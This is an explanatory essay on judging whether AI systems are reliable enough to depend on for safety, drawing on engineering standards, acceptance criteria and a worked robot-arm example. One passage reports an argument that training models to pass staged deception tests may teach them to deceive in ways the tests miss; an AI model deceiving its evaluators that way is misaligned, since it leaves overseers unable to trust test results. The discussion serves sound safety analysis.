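# Deciding whether an AI system is reliable enough to depend on for safety

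## What it means to depend on an AI system for safety

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls, railway signals, radiation therapy machines and the emergency shutdown systems of nuclear reactors. Engineers have spent decades learning how to decide when such systems are good enough to use, and in some industries the record is very good. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by an expert committee of the US National Academies, puts the fatality risk of commercial jet flights in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

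Manufacturers now equip cars, medical devices and industrial robots with machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples. Before people rely on such a program to prevent harm, someone has to decide that it fails rarely enough and that the evidence for this is good enough.

Most AI products don't need to be reliable enough to depend on for safety. A film recommendation service that makes three poor suggestions in every hundred is still a good service. In a hypothetical factory, a robot arm moves heavy parts while a camera films the floor around it. A neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training) classifies each image as containing a person or not, and a controller stops the arm when a person comes near. If people come near ten times a day, 250 days a year, and the network misses three approaches in a hundred,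 the arm keeps moving beside a person about 75 times a year. Most of those misses will injure nobody, because the person steps back or the arm is elsewhere. But the factory cannot count on that, so an error rate that is acceptable for film recommendations is too high here.

### Reliability, robustness, safety and security

People often use these four words as if they meant the same thing.

Reliability is the probability that a system does what its users require of it, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's risk framework, adopts a very similar definition from an international standard. The conditions matter as much as the number. If a camera system stops a robot arm on 9,999 of 10,000 approaches in daylight, that rate may not hold at night.

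Robustness describes how well performance holds up when conditions differ from those of training and testing. Steven Byrnes illustrates how it differs from reliability in the discussion under his essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*. A car might work 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track but 10% of the time, or never, in cold rain. That car is reliable on the track but not robust. Researchers often define robustness formally for neural networks. A model f is robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ within some small distance ε of x. Choosing the distance is hard because blurring, tilting and darkening an image change it in different ways.

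Safety is a property of the whole system and its surroundings. The chapter *Safety* in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning illustrates this with an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A tank with thinner walls can be safer if it has a relief valve that releases gas early. Similarly, a perfect person detector in the factory would not protect anyone if the arm took too long to stop.

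Security concerns people who try to make a system fail or gain access they should not have. The same textbook chapter shows an attack in which small stickers on a stop sign led a model to classify it as a speed limit sign. This is also a failure of robustness, but an attacker chose the conditions. Ordinary test results give little guidance on such cases because attackers look for inputs that the testers left out.

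### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Engineers count a protective system's failures in one of two ways, depending on how often it has to act. They call each such occasion a demand. IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, classifies systems as low-demand mode below about one demand a year and as high-demand or continuous mode above that. The classification also depends on how the demand rate compares with how often staff test the equipment. An emergency shutdown valve in a chemical plant may wait years for its first demand. Fly-by-wire flight controls, an example in Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, work throughout the flight.

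For the valve, the useful number is the probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that it fails on an occasion when the plant needs it. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, define the average as

PFD_avg = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ PFD(t) dt,

where τ is the time between tests and PFD(t) is the probability that the valve has already failed by time t after the last test. If valves of this type jam at a constant low rate λ, then PFD(t) is roughly λt and the average comes to λτ/2. A valve that jams once in a hundred years on average, and that staff test once a year, has an average probability of failure on demand of 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005, or one in 200. Monthly tests bring this down to about one in 2,400 with the same valve. To find how often an accident can start, one multiplies by the demand rate. With yearly tests and one demand every ten years, the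 plant should expect an unanswered emergency about once in 2,000 years.

A dangerous failure in flight controls can lead to a hazard almost at once, so engineers measure how often such failures occur per hour. The factory camera belongs in the same category because people approach the arm every day. Its tests give a failure rate per approach, which engineers have to convert to a rate per hour. If the system misses one approach in 10,000, and there are 1.25 approaches an hour, it fails dangerously about once in 8,000 hours of operation, which is four years at this factory.

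The valve and the network fail in different ways, which the formulas don't show. A jammed valve stays jammed until someone repairs it, but a network's failure depends on the image, so it can miss one person and detect the next a minute later. A monthly test with a cooperative colleague in good light will show that the camera and the controller still work, but it provides very little evidence about whether the network will detect a worker crouching behind a pallet.

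### Risk, and failures that nobody notices

Safety engineers treat risk as a combination of the probability of a harmful event and its severity. A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer describes how they assess it in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opposes building superhuman AI. Assessors estimate the probability of each event over a fixed period, usually a year, and round it to the nearest power of ten. They sort injuries into classes from first aid to death and plot the results on a grid. They estimate the risk twice, once without any safeguards (the inherent risk) and once with all of them in place (the residual risk). Relying on a system means accepting its residual risk, and the acceptable level varies a great deal between industries.

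The same essay separates evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tyre within seconds, but a flat spare in the boot can go unnoticed for years, until another tyre fails. Protective equipment is especially prone to hidden failure because it is idle most of the time.

The factory camera can fail in both ways. If the network mistakes a hanging coat for a person, the arm stops, production halts and somebody complains. If it cannot recognise a person in an unfamiliar protective suit, nobody notices until someone wearing one walks up to the arm. Staff will therefore hear a lot about false alarms and almost nothing about the errors that can kill. There is a real danger that they will respond by making the system less sensitive.

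The essay raises a further concern about the most capable AI models. Developers place models in staged situations that tempt them to deceive, and learn something when a model does so. If they then train the model to pass those tests, they may teach it to deceive in ways the tests do not catch. The author offers this as an argument about incentives in training and does not measure how often it happens.

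### How engineers earn trust in a component

From 2015 to 2021, Byrnes worked alongside high-reliability engineers on missile guidance systems and on a sensor package that had to operate inside the sun's corona. He says he did not do this kind of engineering himself. He describes the engineers' method roughly as follows.

1. The engineers know exactly what the component must do. A specification might call for a measurement of a given quantity every so many milliseconds, with limits on noise and drift.
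2. They know the conditions in which it must work, including temperatures, vibration, loads and possible attackers.
3. They have a model of how it works, which runs from the tolerances of the parts up to the performance of the whole and which predicts that the design will succeed. The model includes the chance that parts break, and so shows where the design needs spares, margins and inspections.
4. They compare that model with simulations and laboratory tests. The tests produce large amounts of measurements, and a mismatch with the prediction points to something that the engineers had not thought of, even when the component "passes".
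5. They run realistic full-scale tests and again compare the measurements with the predictions.

In *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, Dietterich (2025) also begins safety work with the system's intended scope and the domain in which it will operate.

The third step matters most. Nobody could test the solar sensor inside the corona before launch, so the mission was its first full-scale test, and the sensor worked. The team had good reason to expect this because they had a model that had correctly predicted the results of radiation, vacuum and heat tests and also covered conditions that no laboratory could reproduce. Without such a model, a long list of passed tests would have supported a much weaker claim.

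### What a neural network lacks

The factory can specify that the installation as a whole must stop the arm before any person comes within its reach. But nobody knows how to specify, in terms of pixel values, what makes an image contain a person. Developers instead collect images, have people label them, and run a procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network makes few errors on those images. For a learned component, as the National Academies put it, the training examples are the specification. That specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible image.

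The operating conditions are also hard to specify. An engineer can list dim light, dust and steam, but it is hard to say what the training images cover, because a camera image has so many pixels that any two images differ greatly. With current methods, it is also difficult to tell whether a new image resembles anything from training. Unfamiliar situations are normal in a place like a public road, and less so in a fenced part of a factory.

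Engineers also lack a model of how a neural network works. In conventional software, a programmer can point to the line that orders a robot arm to stop and trace what leads to it. Nobody wrote the network line by line, and engineers cannot yet read its numbers well enough to find the gaps in what it learned. One network that distinguished bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence for bears, so it would have scored well on test photographs with the same pattern. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues from this contrast that engineers can vouch for conventional software because they know exactly how it works, but should treat AI components as black boxes they do not trust.

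Some AI systems can also give different outputs for the same input. A language model usually picks each word at random, according to probabilities it has computed, so it can answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. Passing a test once therefore doesn't show that the model would reliably pass it again.

Testing is most of what remains of the traditional sequence. It is valuable when the tests closely resemble real use, but less so as real use diverges from them, because there is no model for extrapolating the results.

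Byrnes thinks the problem is even worse for a future AI that could found and run a company, because its whole value would lie in doing things nobody had thought to specify. A commenter answered that engineers could still pursue very high reliability on narrow tasks and build from there. Byrnes replied with the example of the car on the dry track. The commenter has a point about the factory camera, which does one job in one place, but Byrnes's argument gets stronger as systems become more general.

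### Two engineering cultures

The National Academies committee examined this problem for physical systems such as cars, medical robots and the power grid, but not for chatbots. Its findings describe the state of knowledge at the end of 2024. The central finding is that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, which must be reconciled before machine learning can provide its promised benefits in safety-critical work. The committee also found that the two groups have very little contact.

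Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, reports how committee members at a webinar explained the divide between machine learning researchers and safety engineers. Thomas Dietterich said that machine learning researchers generally look at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where a machine might hit a person. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, said that when designing a system, safety engineers restrict its domain until they can reach the performance they need, whereas machine learning researchers want one model that works everywhere.

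The National Academies compare the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, which they call a common baseline for safety-critical systems. They give the best accuracy as 97.0%, which means an error rate of 3%, thirty million times the baseline. This comparison is rough. The 97% figure comes from a 2019 paper and measures accuracy per photograph, while engineers usually state targets like 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation and reserve them for the most catastrophic failures. A camera that films a person for several seconds also has many chances to detect them, though successive frames look alike and the network will tend to repeat its mistake. Many safety functions can tolerate error rates far above one in a billion. Still, a change of units would not eliminate a factor of thirty million, and the committee concluded that existing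 machine learning methods cannot bridge the gap alone.

The committee explains that training to minimise average error allows mistakes on rare cases in exchange for better results on common ones, and in safety work the rare cases are often the dangerous ones. It wants learned components that maintain a verified level of accuracy across their whole operating domain and signal when they are uncertain. It also wants designers to assume errors will happen and build systems that tolerate them, for example by adding radar in case a camera fails. Bloomfield and Rushby rely almost entirely on the second approach, because they consider attempts to make the AI itself trustworthy intrinsically difficult and unlikely to produce credible evidence. Both accept that the component will sometimes be wrong, but they differ on how much effort to spend on improving it.

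The National Academies committee also criticised how, with fast-moving machine learning products, people can come to presume that a system works until it visibly fails. It wants manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it comes into broad use. The problem has continued since the study. In March 2026 the New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, still judged that the difficulty of using machine learning in safety-critical applications sharply limits its economic effect.

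Deciding whether to depend on an AI system for safety can be done in eight steps. Someone states what people will rely on the system to do, and in what conditions. They set an acceptable failure rate, test the system against it, and allow for conditions the tests missed. They add safeguards and write down the argument for relying on the system, which engineers call a safety case. A person with the authority to refuse then approves or rejects the system. If it is approved, the operator keeps checking the decision against what happens in use.

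## Stating what is relied on, by whom and under what conditions

Before anyone can choose a failure rate or run a test, somebody has to state what people will rely on the system to do. Many people start with a simpler question, "Would I trust this with my safety?", which is a rule of thumb with no known author. Versions of it include a 2024 podcast episode from Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, titled *Would you board a plane safety-tested by GenAI?*, and a conference talk by MathWorks, which sells engineering software, titled *Would you trust your AI model with your life?* The question is a useful place to start, but engineers cannot test a yes-or-no answer.

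### What the question does well

The question makes people think about failure. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a family in a taxi that reaches a drawbridge just as it begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. In a table of test results, the same jump would appear as a 99% success rate, which might look good.

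Asking makers to rely on their own system exposes claims they would not stake anything on. If a vendor calls a person detector safe but will not walk up to the moving robot arm, the factory has reason to doubt the claim. US Army parachute riggers, who pack parachutes for other soldiers, promise in the Rigger's Pledge to stand ready to jump with any parachute they have certified, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service.

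The Army relies on more than the pledge. Witte reports in *Army Parachute Riggers Strive for Safe Landings* that riggers who do not jump at least every three months may not pack or inspect parachutes. Each parachute also goes through 13 checks, including one by a jumpmaster at the airfield, and carries the names of its packer and inspectors. Having to jump gives riggers a reason to be careful, and the checks are there to find the mistakes they make anyway.

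### Where it goes wrong

Someone can sincerely believe a system is safe to depend on and be wrong. The submersible Titan imploded in June 2023 on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. *OceanGate's Titan sub implosion was preventable* (Bahgat, 2025) reports that they included the head of OceanGate, the company that owned the vessel. *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (U.S. Coast Guard, 2025) reports that investigators found the company's design, certification, maintenance and inspection inadequate. The vessel's monitoring system had produced data during the 2022 expedition that called for action, but OceanGate took none. Passengers could infer from the company head's presence that he trusted the vessel, but not that the hull was sound.

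Software engineers once made a similar inference about airliners. CERIAS's *Short, Random Thought on Testing* (2015), a blog post from a security research centre at Purdue University, retells a story it calls probably apocryphal. In the story, Airbus proved its flight software correct mathematically, while Boeing reviewed and tested its software and then made the programmers fly on the first test flights. Most of the engineers who exchanged the story felt more comfortable on a Boeing. The story contains no failure rates, so their comfort rested on what they supposed about the programmers' motives. Putting the programmers on test flights would also be poor security, because one saboteur could destroy the prototype and kill its programmers.

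The person who says whether they would rely on the system may not be the person at risk. The engineer who trained the factory's network might happily walk up to the arm, because she knows the network's weaknesses and approaches upright, in good light, from the side the camera sees best. A cleaner, whom nobody has asked, faces a different risk when he crawls under the arm at night to fetch a dropped bolt.

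People also come to trust a system because they have got used to it. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, a study by IIHS, a US road safety institute, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed ten volunteers who spent a month driving Volvos that could steer within a lane and keep their distance from the car ahead. By the end they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) applied the same analysis to 29 drivers in three groups. With the steering system on, two groups were more prone to distraction or hands-free driving in the second fortnight than in the first. The third group was inattentive throughout. The samples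 are small, but all show drivers paying less attention to the road with the automation than without it.

A month without dangerous errors gives a driver little reason to supervise a driving system less closely. If a system makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours on average and each driver uses it for 20 hours a month, about 98% of drivers will see no error in their first month. With a system ten times as reliable, about 99.8% would see none, so a driver who has seen no errors can hardly tell which system they have.

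Something similar may be happening with Claude Code, a program from the AI developer Anthropic that writes and runs software for users. New users let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, citing Anthropic's data, reports that the share is over 40% after 750 sessions. This is weaker evidence of complacency than the driving studies because experienced users also interrupt the program more often, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They may have changed how they supervise it rather than stopped supervising it.

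One person's tolerance for a risk also doesn't establish that the risk is acceptable across all users. Suppose a product carries a yearly death risk of 1 in 10,000 and a user finds that acceptable. If she knows 500 other users, she will hear of a death among them about once in 20 years, so her experience gives her little reason to reconsider. In a workshop with ten employees, the same individual risk would mean one death in 1,000 years. But if a billion people use the product, it kills 100,000 of them every year. The risk might be acceptable to her whether ten people or a billion share it, but a manufacturer or a regulator has to consider the total number of deaths.

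### From a question to a claim

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, organise the engineering of critical systems around four questions.

1. What is the system? Hazards lie in the surroundings, so the answer has to cover the surroundings as well as the equipment.
2. How good does it have to be? Somebody has to decide which risks are tolerable, to whom and in what circumstances.
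3. How does the seriousness of a failure change the way engineers develop the system? Greater danger calls for more rigorous work and for checkers who are more independent of the developers.
4. How much should anyone trust it? The answer needs a structured argument, and the amount of confidence required depends on the decision at stake.

Someone who asks "would I trust this?" begins with trust and skips the work that could justify it.

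Experience in aviation suggests that most of the danger comes from getting the claim itself wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They attribute the failures to the requirements and to the analysis of hazards and surroundings on which the requirements were based. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two of these aircraft crashed. The requirements did not account for the sensor failing, so showing that the software met them would not have prevented the crashes.

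A checkable claim must include the system boundary, the function, the operating conditions, the people exposed, and the AI's role in protecting them.

The system boundary determines what the claim covers. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but it assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft, never by itself. Likewise, the factory cannot buy a person detector that is safe by itself, so its claim has to cover the camera, the network, the controller and the brakes, together with the people who clean the lens and the supplier who sends updates. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers often draw the boundary too tightly around the equipment or the algorithm. If the supplier retrains the network, the factory is making a claim about a different system and needs to look at the evidence again.

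The function is an effect in the world, so the factory should claim that the arm stops in time, not that the network detects people. Engineers then look for ways the function itself could cause harm. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system that is added to protect an electronics bay but creates new hazards if it fails. In the factory, a sudden stop might shake a heavy part loose from the gripper.

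Operating conditions limit the claim to situations for which someone has evidence, because, as Byrnes stresses, a good result in one setting may not hold in another. Staff must also keep to these conditions, so if the claim assumes that the overhead lights are on, they must not run the arm when the lights are off.

Whether a system is safe enough depends on how many people are exposed to it and how they behave. Trained operators use many critical systems, such as aircraft, so the designers can assume a certain level of skill. Members of the public are less predictable and use systems in ways the designers never intended. For example, a claim that a factory system is safe around 12 trained workers does not cover a school party touring the factory.

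This is difficult for companies that sell general-purpose AI models, because they do not know where their customers will use them. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the application's developer has to define its surroundings, analyse the hazards and set the safety requirements. The model's maker can supply evidence for that work but cannot do it in advance for every customer.

### Barrier or adviser

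An AI system can be the only safeguard against an injury, one of several safeguards, or an adviser to a human who makes the decision. An error rate that is harmless in one of these roles can be intolerable in another. At a July 2026 meeting, Stephan Rabanser of Princeton said that full automation requires far higher reliability than assistance, where a human still acts as the backstop (summarised by the research organisation FAR.AI in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, 2026).

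How much the human helps depends on how many errors the human catches. If the AI makes a dangerous error with probability p, and the human catches a share c of those errors, then the chance that an error gets through is

p × (1 − c).

Suppose the AI errs once in 1,000 cases and an attentive supervisor catches nine errors in ten. One error in 10,000 cases gets through. If the supervisor grows used to the system and catches only half, the rate rises fivefold, to one in 2,000, even though the AI has not changed. A claim that treats the AI as an adviser therefore needs evidence about the supervisor as well, and the driving studies are a reason not to assume that the share of errors the supervisor catches stays constant.

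Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, draws a similar distinction between roles. In an online discussion he compared current AI models to employees who have skills that tests can measure but who "with some small probability could do something completely crazy". Such employees can do useful work under supervision, but an employer would not fully trust them with sensitive infrastructure. Barak was content for a model to look for anomalies in a data centre as an additional layer of security, provided that it replaced no humans and nobody relied on it to succeed every time. He considered it a completely different matter to let models run large training jobs with little or no supervision.

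Barak's distinction is harder to apply in medicine. He counted a language model connected to a surgical robot as safety-critical, but not a chatbot that answers questions from doctors or patients, because the chatbot does not make the decision by itself. Another participant thought healthcare as a whole looked safety-critical. Barak's classification seems right when a doctor checks the chatbot's answer against a reference. But a patient at home who asks about a dose may have no way to check the answer. In that case, although the chatbot is nominally an adviser, c is close to zero because nothing else would catch its mistake.

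In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), an essay on his blog Windows on Theory, Barak writes that partial success in making AI follow human intent, which he calls the "uncanny valley" of alignment, worries him more than total failure. People would not hand sensitive work to a model that failed constantly, but they might hand it to one that failed rarely and then discover the dangerous exceptions too late.

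Barak thinks researchers lack a way to push the failure probability as low as the task requires. He compares the problem with cryptography, where a longer key reduces an attacker's chance of success exponentially. With an ideal cipher, adding ten bits to the key makes a correct guess about 1,000 times less likely. Nobody yet knows how much extra training or computing a comparable gain in an AI's obedience would require. Barak is optimistic that researchers can solve the problem, but he wants "multiple 9's of reliability" before anyone uses AI in applications that need it. He also doubts that market pressure alone will get the work funded.

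### Can anyone specify an open-ended task?

The factory can write down what its camera system must do. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can do the same for an AI that takes on almost any task.

Joshua Achiam, whom Byrnes introduces as OpenAI's head of mission alignment, has argued since 2021 that AI safety researchers should adopt the practices of other engineering professions. In 2022 he said the most important thing they could do was write a specification, hundreds of pages long, setting out specific behaviours and "acceptable error tolerances" for each area of use.

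Byrnes wrote *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* partly as a reply, and his counterexample is an AI that founds and runs a company. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have told him how to run a modern cloud computing business, because the idea did not exist. Byrnes's answer to what such an AI should be doing on a given day is "Nobody knows!" The AI would also make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to check them.

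A commenter under the essay replies that engineers can specify what the system must not do, and recommends STAMP and STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed to prevent industrial accidents. Engineers using these methods list the unwanted outcomes, then the system states in which outside events could cause them. For example, if lightning must not strike a device, the design has to prevent the device from being outside during a thunderstorm. The engineers do not have to specify everything else the device does.

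Byrnes had anticipated a version of this in which the AI must not break the law. He argues that if a clever AI follows only the letter of a list of prohibitions, it will find loopholes however long the list is. If it follows their spirit, a single rule, "Don't do bad things", would serve as well as 300 pages. He thinks nobody knows how to build an AI that does either with the assurance that engineers expect of a bridge.

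This reply is strong against rules that the AI itself has to interpret and obey, but weaker against limits that other people or machines enforce. If a company withholds permission to delete its customer database, an AI that misreads its instructions still cannot delete it, as long as the access controls hold. The approach works when engineers can name the dangerous states and control how the system enters them, as they can for a robot arm. An AI that runs a company could cause harm in countless ways that nobody had listed, and in that case Byrnes has the better argument.

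Byrnes and Achiam agree more than they appear to in their exchange. Byrnes regards the engineers' practices as the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time. He expects a useful specification to describe an AI's motivation or disposition rather than its actions, but admits he does not know how to write one.

Meanwhile, developers are writing specifications for their existing models. At FAR.AI's meeting, Jiayu Shen presented one from the Chinese company Alibaba. It turns six principles into 43 guidelines and ranks whose instructions take priority. Alibaba publishes the text and uses questionnaires to find rules that members of the public read differently from how the drafters meant them. This is a benefit of writing rules down, because a tester cannot score compliance with a rule that two people understand differently. But Shen said that checking a model's consistency with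 the whole document remains an unsolved problem.

Developers have made less progress on Achiam's error tolerances. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told the same meeting that the field does not quantify reliability at all. There are benchmarks for how well a model writes code, he said, but none for how often it will destroy a working database. He wants developers to state safety properties before testing whether they hold. MLCommons, an industry body that develops AI benchmarks, also recommends defining the desired behaviour before measuring how reliably a system delivers it.

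### The factory's claim

The robot arm is a much easier case, and its owners can fill in all five parts.

| Part of the claim | What the factory writes down |
|---|---|
| System boundary | Camera, network, controller and brakes, with the current software version and the cleaning schedule for the lens |
| Function | Stop the arm before a person who crosses the yellow line comes within its reach |
| Operating conditions | Indoors, overhead lights on, lens clean, people at walking pace in the factory's standard work clothes |
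| People exposed | 12 trained workers and the night cleaner; visitors stay outside the fence |
| Role | Sole barrier: nothing else stops the arm |

The yellow line lies two metres outside the arm's reach. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers that distance in 1.25 seconds, so the camera, network, controller and brakes together have 1.25 seconds to stop the arm. The line also defines what counts as a demand on the system, namely someone crossing it while the arm is moving. For each demand, an observer can tell from a video recording whether the system stopped the arm in time.

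The conditions may prove too narrow, because the claim does not cover a night cleaner who crawls or a worker who runs. The factory can forbid crawling and running near the arm, or widen the claim and collect evidence for those cases. But a rule that people regularly break would not protect them.

With a second shift, people now approach the arm 20 times a day, 250 days a year, which makes 5,000 demands a year. The owners assume that one missed stop in ten injures someone. If the system misses a fraction p of approaches, the expected number of injuries a year is

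5,000 × p × 1/10 = 500p.

A system that misses three approaches in a hundred would injure about 15 people a year, while one that misses one in 10,000 would injure someone about once in 20 years. The factory can count the approaches, but the figure of one in ten is a guess. If the true figure is one in five, there will be twice as many injuries. The owners still have to decide how large a p they can accept.

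## Setting the failure rate that would be acceptable

The factory's owners should decide how large a p they can accept before they see any test results. Engineers call such a limit an acceptance criterion. If the owners buy the camera system first and then measure how often it misses people, they will be tempted to accept whatever rate they find. The reliability engineer's essay for MIRI describes a similar temptation in the oil industry, where companies facing a plant shutdown typically try everything to avoid it, often including motivated reasoning.

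A complete criterion includes both a failure rate and a level of confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish the two because a system can be very reliable while the evidence for its reliability is weak. The owners might require that the system miss fewer than 2 approaches in 100,000, and that the evidence support this with 95% confidence. Having 95% confidence means using a method whose conclusions are right at least 19 times in 20.

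### Kinds of acceptance criterion

In *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen (2026) writes that authorities, companies or society at large decide what risk is acceptable, depending on the sector. They mostly use one of four kinds of criterion: an absolute limit, a duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonable, a comparison with the system being replaced, or a comparison with a human.

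Aviation uses absolute limits. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a system failure that would normally destroy an airliner and kill several people may happen at most about once in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces this limit to a goal of reducing accidents caused by aircraft systems from about four in every 10 million flying hours to fewer than one. A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each condition was allowed a hundredth of the target rate, or one in a billion per hour.

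IEC 61508 defines tolerable risk as risk that is acceptable in a given context, "based on the current values of society". Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, objects that the standard doesn't explain how to determine those values or who accepts the risk. More than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads, about one person in 15,000, and people kept driving, so in some sense they accepted the risk. But the police and the state were also campaigning to reduce the deaths. If the existing death toll showed what a society accepts, every country's roads would count as safe. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the choice of an acceptable failure rate as a social and political decision that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They observe that people seem to tolerate deaths in cars more readily than deaths in aircraft or trains.

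An acceptable failure rate can be made less arbitrary by tying it to risks that people already face. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a rule called minimum endogenous mortality, under which a new system must not significantly increase the risk to the part of the population with the lowest natural death rate. That death rate is so low that a neural network may be unable to meet the resulting targets.

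English law instead requires operators to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They have to keep reducing a risk until the cost and effort of going further are no longer reasonable. Ladkin traces the phrase to a judgment in the 1949 case Edwards v National Coal Board. Dong and colleagues say the nuclear industry is among those that apply the test. The standard becomes stricter as technology improves, which is an advantage over a fixed number. But a system can still be dangerous after its operator has done everything reasonable.

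French law requires a new railway system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration requires makers of new medical devices to show that their devices are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. These rules avoid much of the argument about acceptable failure rates, but they require an existing system for comparison, and companies often use AI for tasks that no machine has done before. The rules can also preserve old weaknesses, since a factory with a poor barrier could replace it with an equally poor one.

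When no earlier machine exists, the obvious comparison is with a person. Dong and colleagues consider average human performance a promising benchmark for many systems that use machine learning, and cite studies of driverless cars whose targets range from "as safe as" human drivers to 100 times safer. Matching humans may not satisfy the public. Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgment that being killed by an autonomous vehicle is 100 times less tolerable than being killed in an accident that a human driver started.

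Human performance can also be a very low standard. The British workplace safety regulator HSE gives 1 in 10 as the typical chance that an operator in a well-designed plant fails to take the right action when needed. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, 1 in 100 may be achievable. These figures describe people responding to alarms, so they are only a rough guide to the factory. But if a worker with a stop button missed one approach in ten, the arm would cause about 50 injuries a year. A camera system that missed one in eleven would be better than the worker and would still cause about 45. A system might also injure fewer people overall than a human supervisor would but more night cleaners, and an average would not show this.

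### Combining a number with a duty to do better

A numerical limit works best together with the reasonably practicable test. Suppose the best network available at a sensible price misses one approach in 200. The developers have done all they reasonably could, but the arm would still injure two or three people a year, so a fixed limit is needed to rule the system out. Now suppose the system meets its limit, and a supplier offers a cheap lens heater that would prevent half of the remaining misses. The reasonably practicable test gives the owners a reason to buy the heater, which the limit alone does not. This second case is especially common in AI, where methods improve so quickly that any fixed list of precautions soon goes out of date.

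The two criteria need different evidence. Tests on images that the developers kept out of training can show whether the network meets its numerical target, but not whether the developers did all they reasonably could. For that, the owners need a record of how the developers chose the data, the model and the training method, and whether they stopped only when further work brought little improvement. This part of the argument is easier to attack because engineers have little data on which precautions make a neural network safer, or by how much.

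### Numerical limits in use

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to how rarely they must fail. Lundteigen compares choosing a level to deciding how much snow a roof must bear, which depends on where in Norway the house is. The software company itemis lists the bands for each level as follows, where 10⁻² means one in 100 and 10⁻⁹ means one in a billion.

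| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors, gives the same low-demand bands, but HSE's page on control systems puts the lowest low-demand figure that anyone may claim at 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the lower limit of the SIL 4 band.

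The bands apply to random hardware failures, such as a valve that jams. According to itemis, engineers cannot meaningfully put a probability on systematic faults, such as a mistake in the specification or the software, so the standard also sets requirements for the development process. A network therefore doesn't qualify as SIL 2 just because its measured error rate falls within the SIL 2 band.

Other limits cover a much wider range.

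| What must not happen | Highest acceptable probability | Counted per | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system failure that normally destroys an airliner | About 1 in 1 billion | Flight hour | FAA |
| A system failure that seriously injures or kills a small number of people on an airliner | About 1 in 10 million | Flight hour | FAA |
| Loss of the crew on a NASA mission | 1 in 270 | Mission | MIRI |
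| One death from a single source of risk at a well-run US refinery | Roughly 1 in 10,000 | Year | MIRI |
| The first atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere (Arthur Compton's limit) | 3 in 1 million | Whole project | MIRI |

The units differ, so the rows do not form a ranking. NASA's limit is by far the loosest, and the MIRI essay puts the actual failure rate of crewed launches even higher, at close to 1%. Everyone involved knows the danger and thinks the work is worth it. The refinery figure is about the same as an average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash. Refineries sometimes tolerate a higher risk while they schedule repairs, but they can shut down the whole plant over the worst risks.

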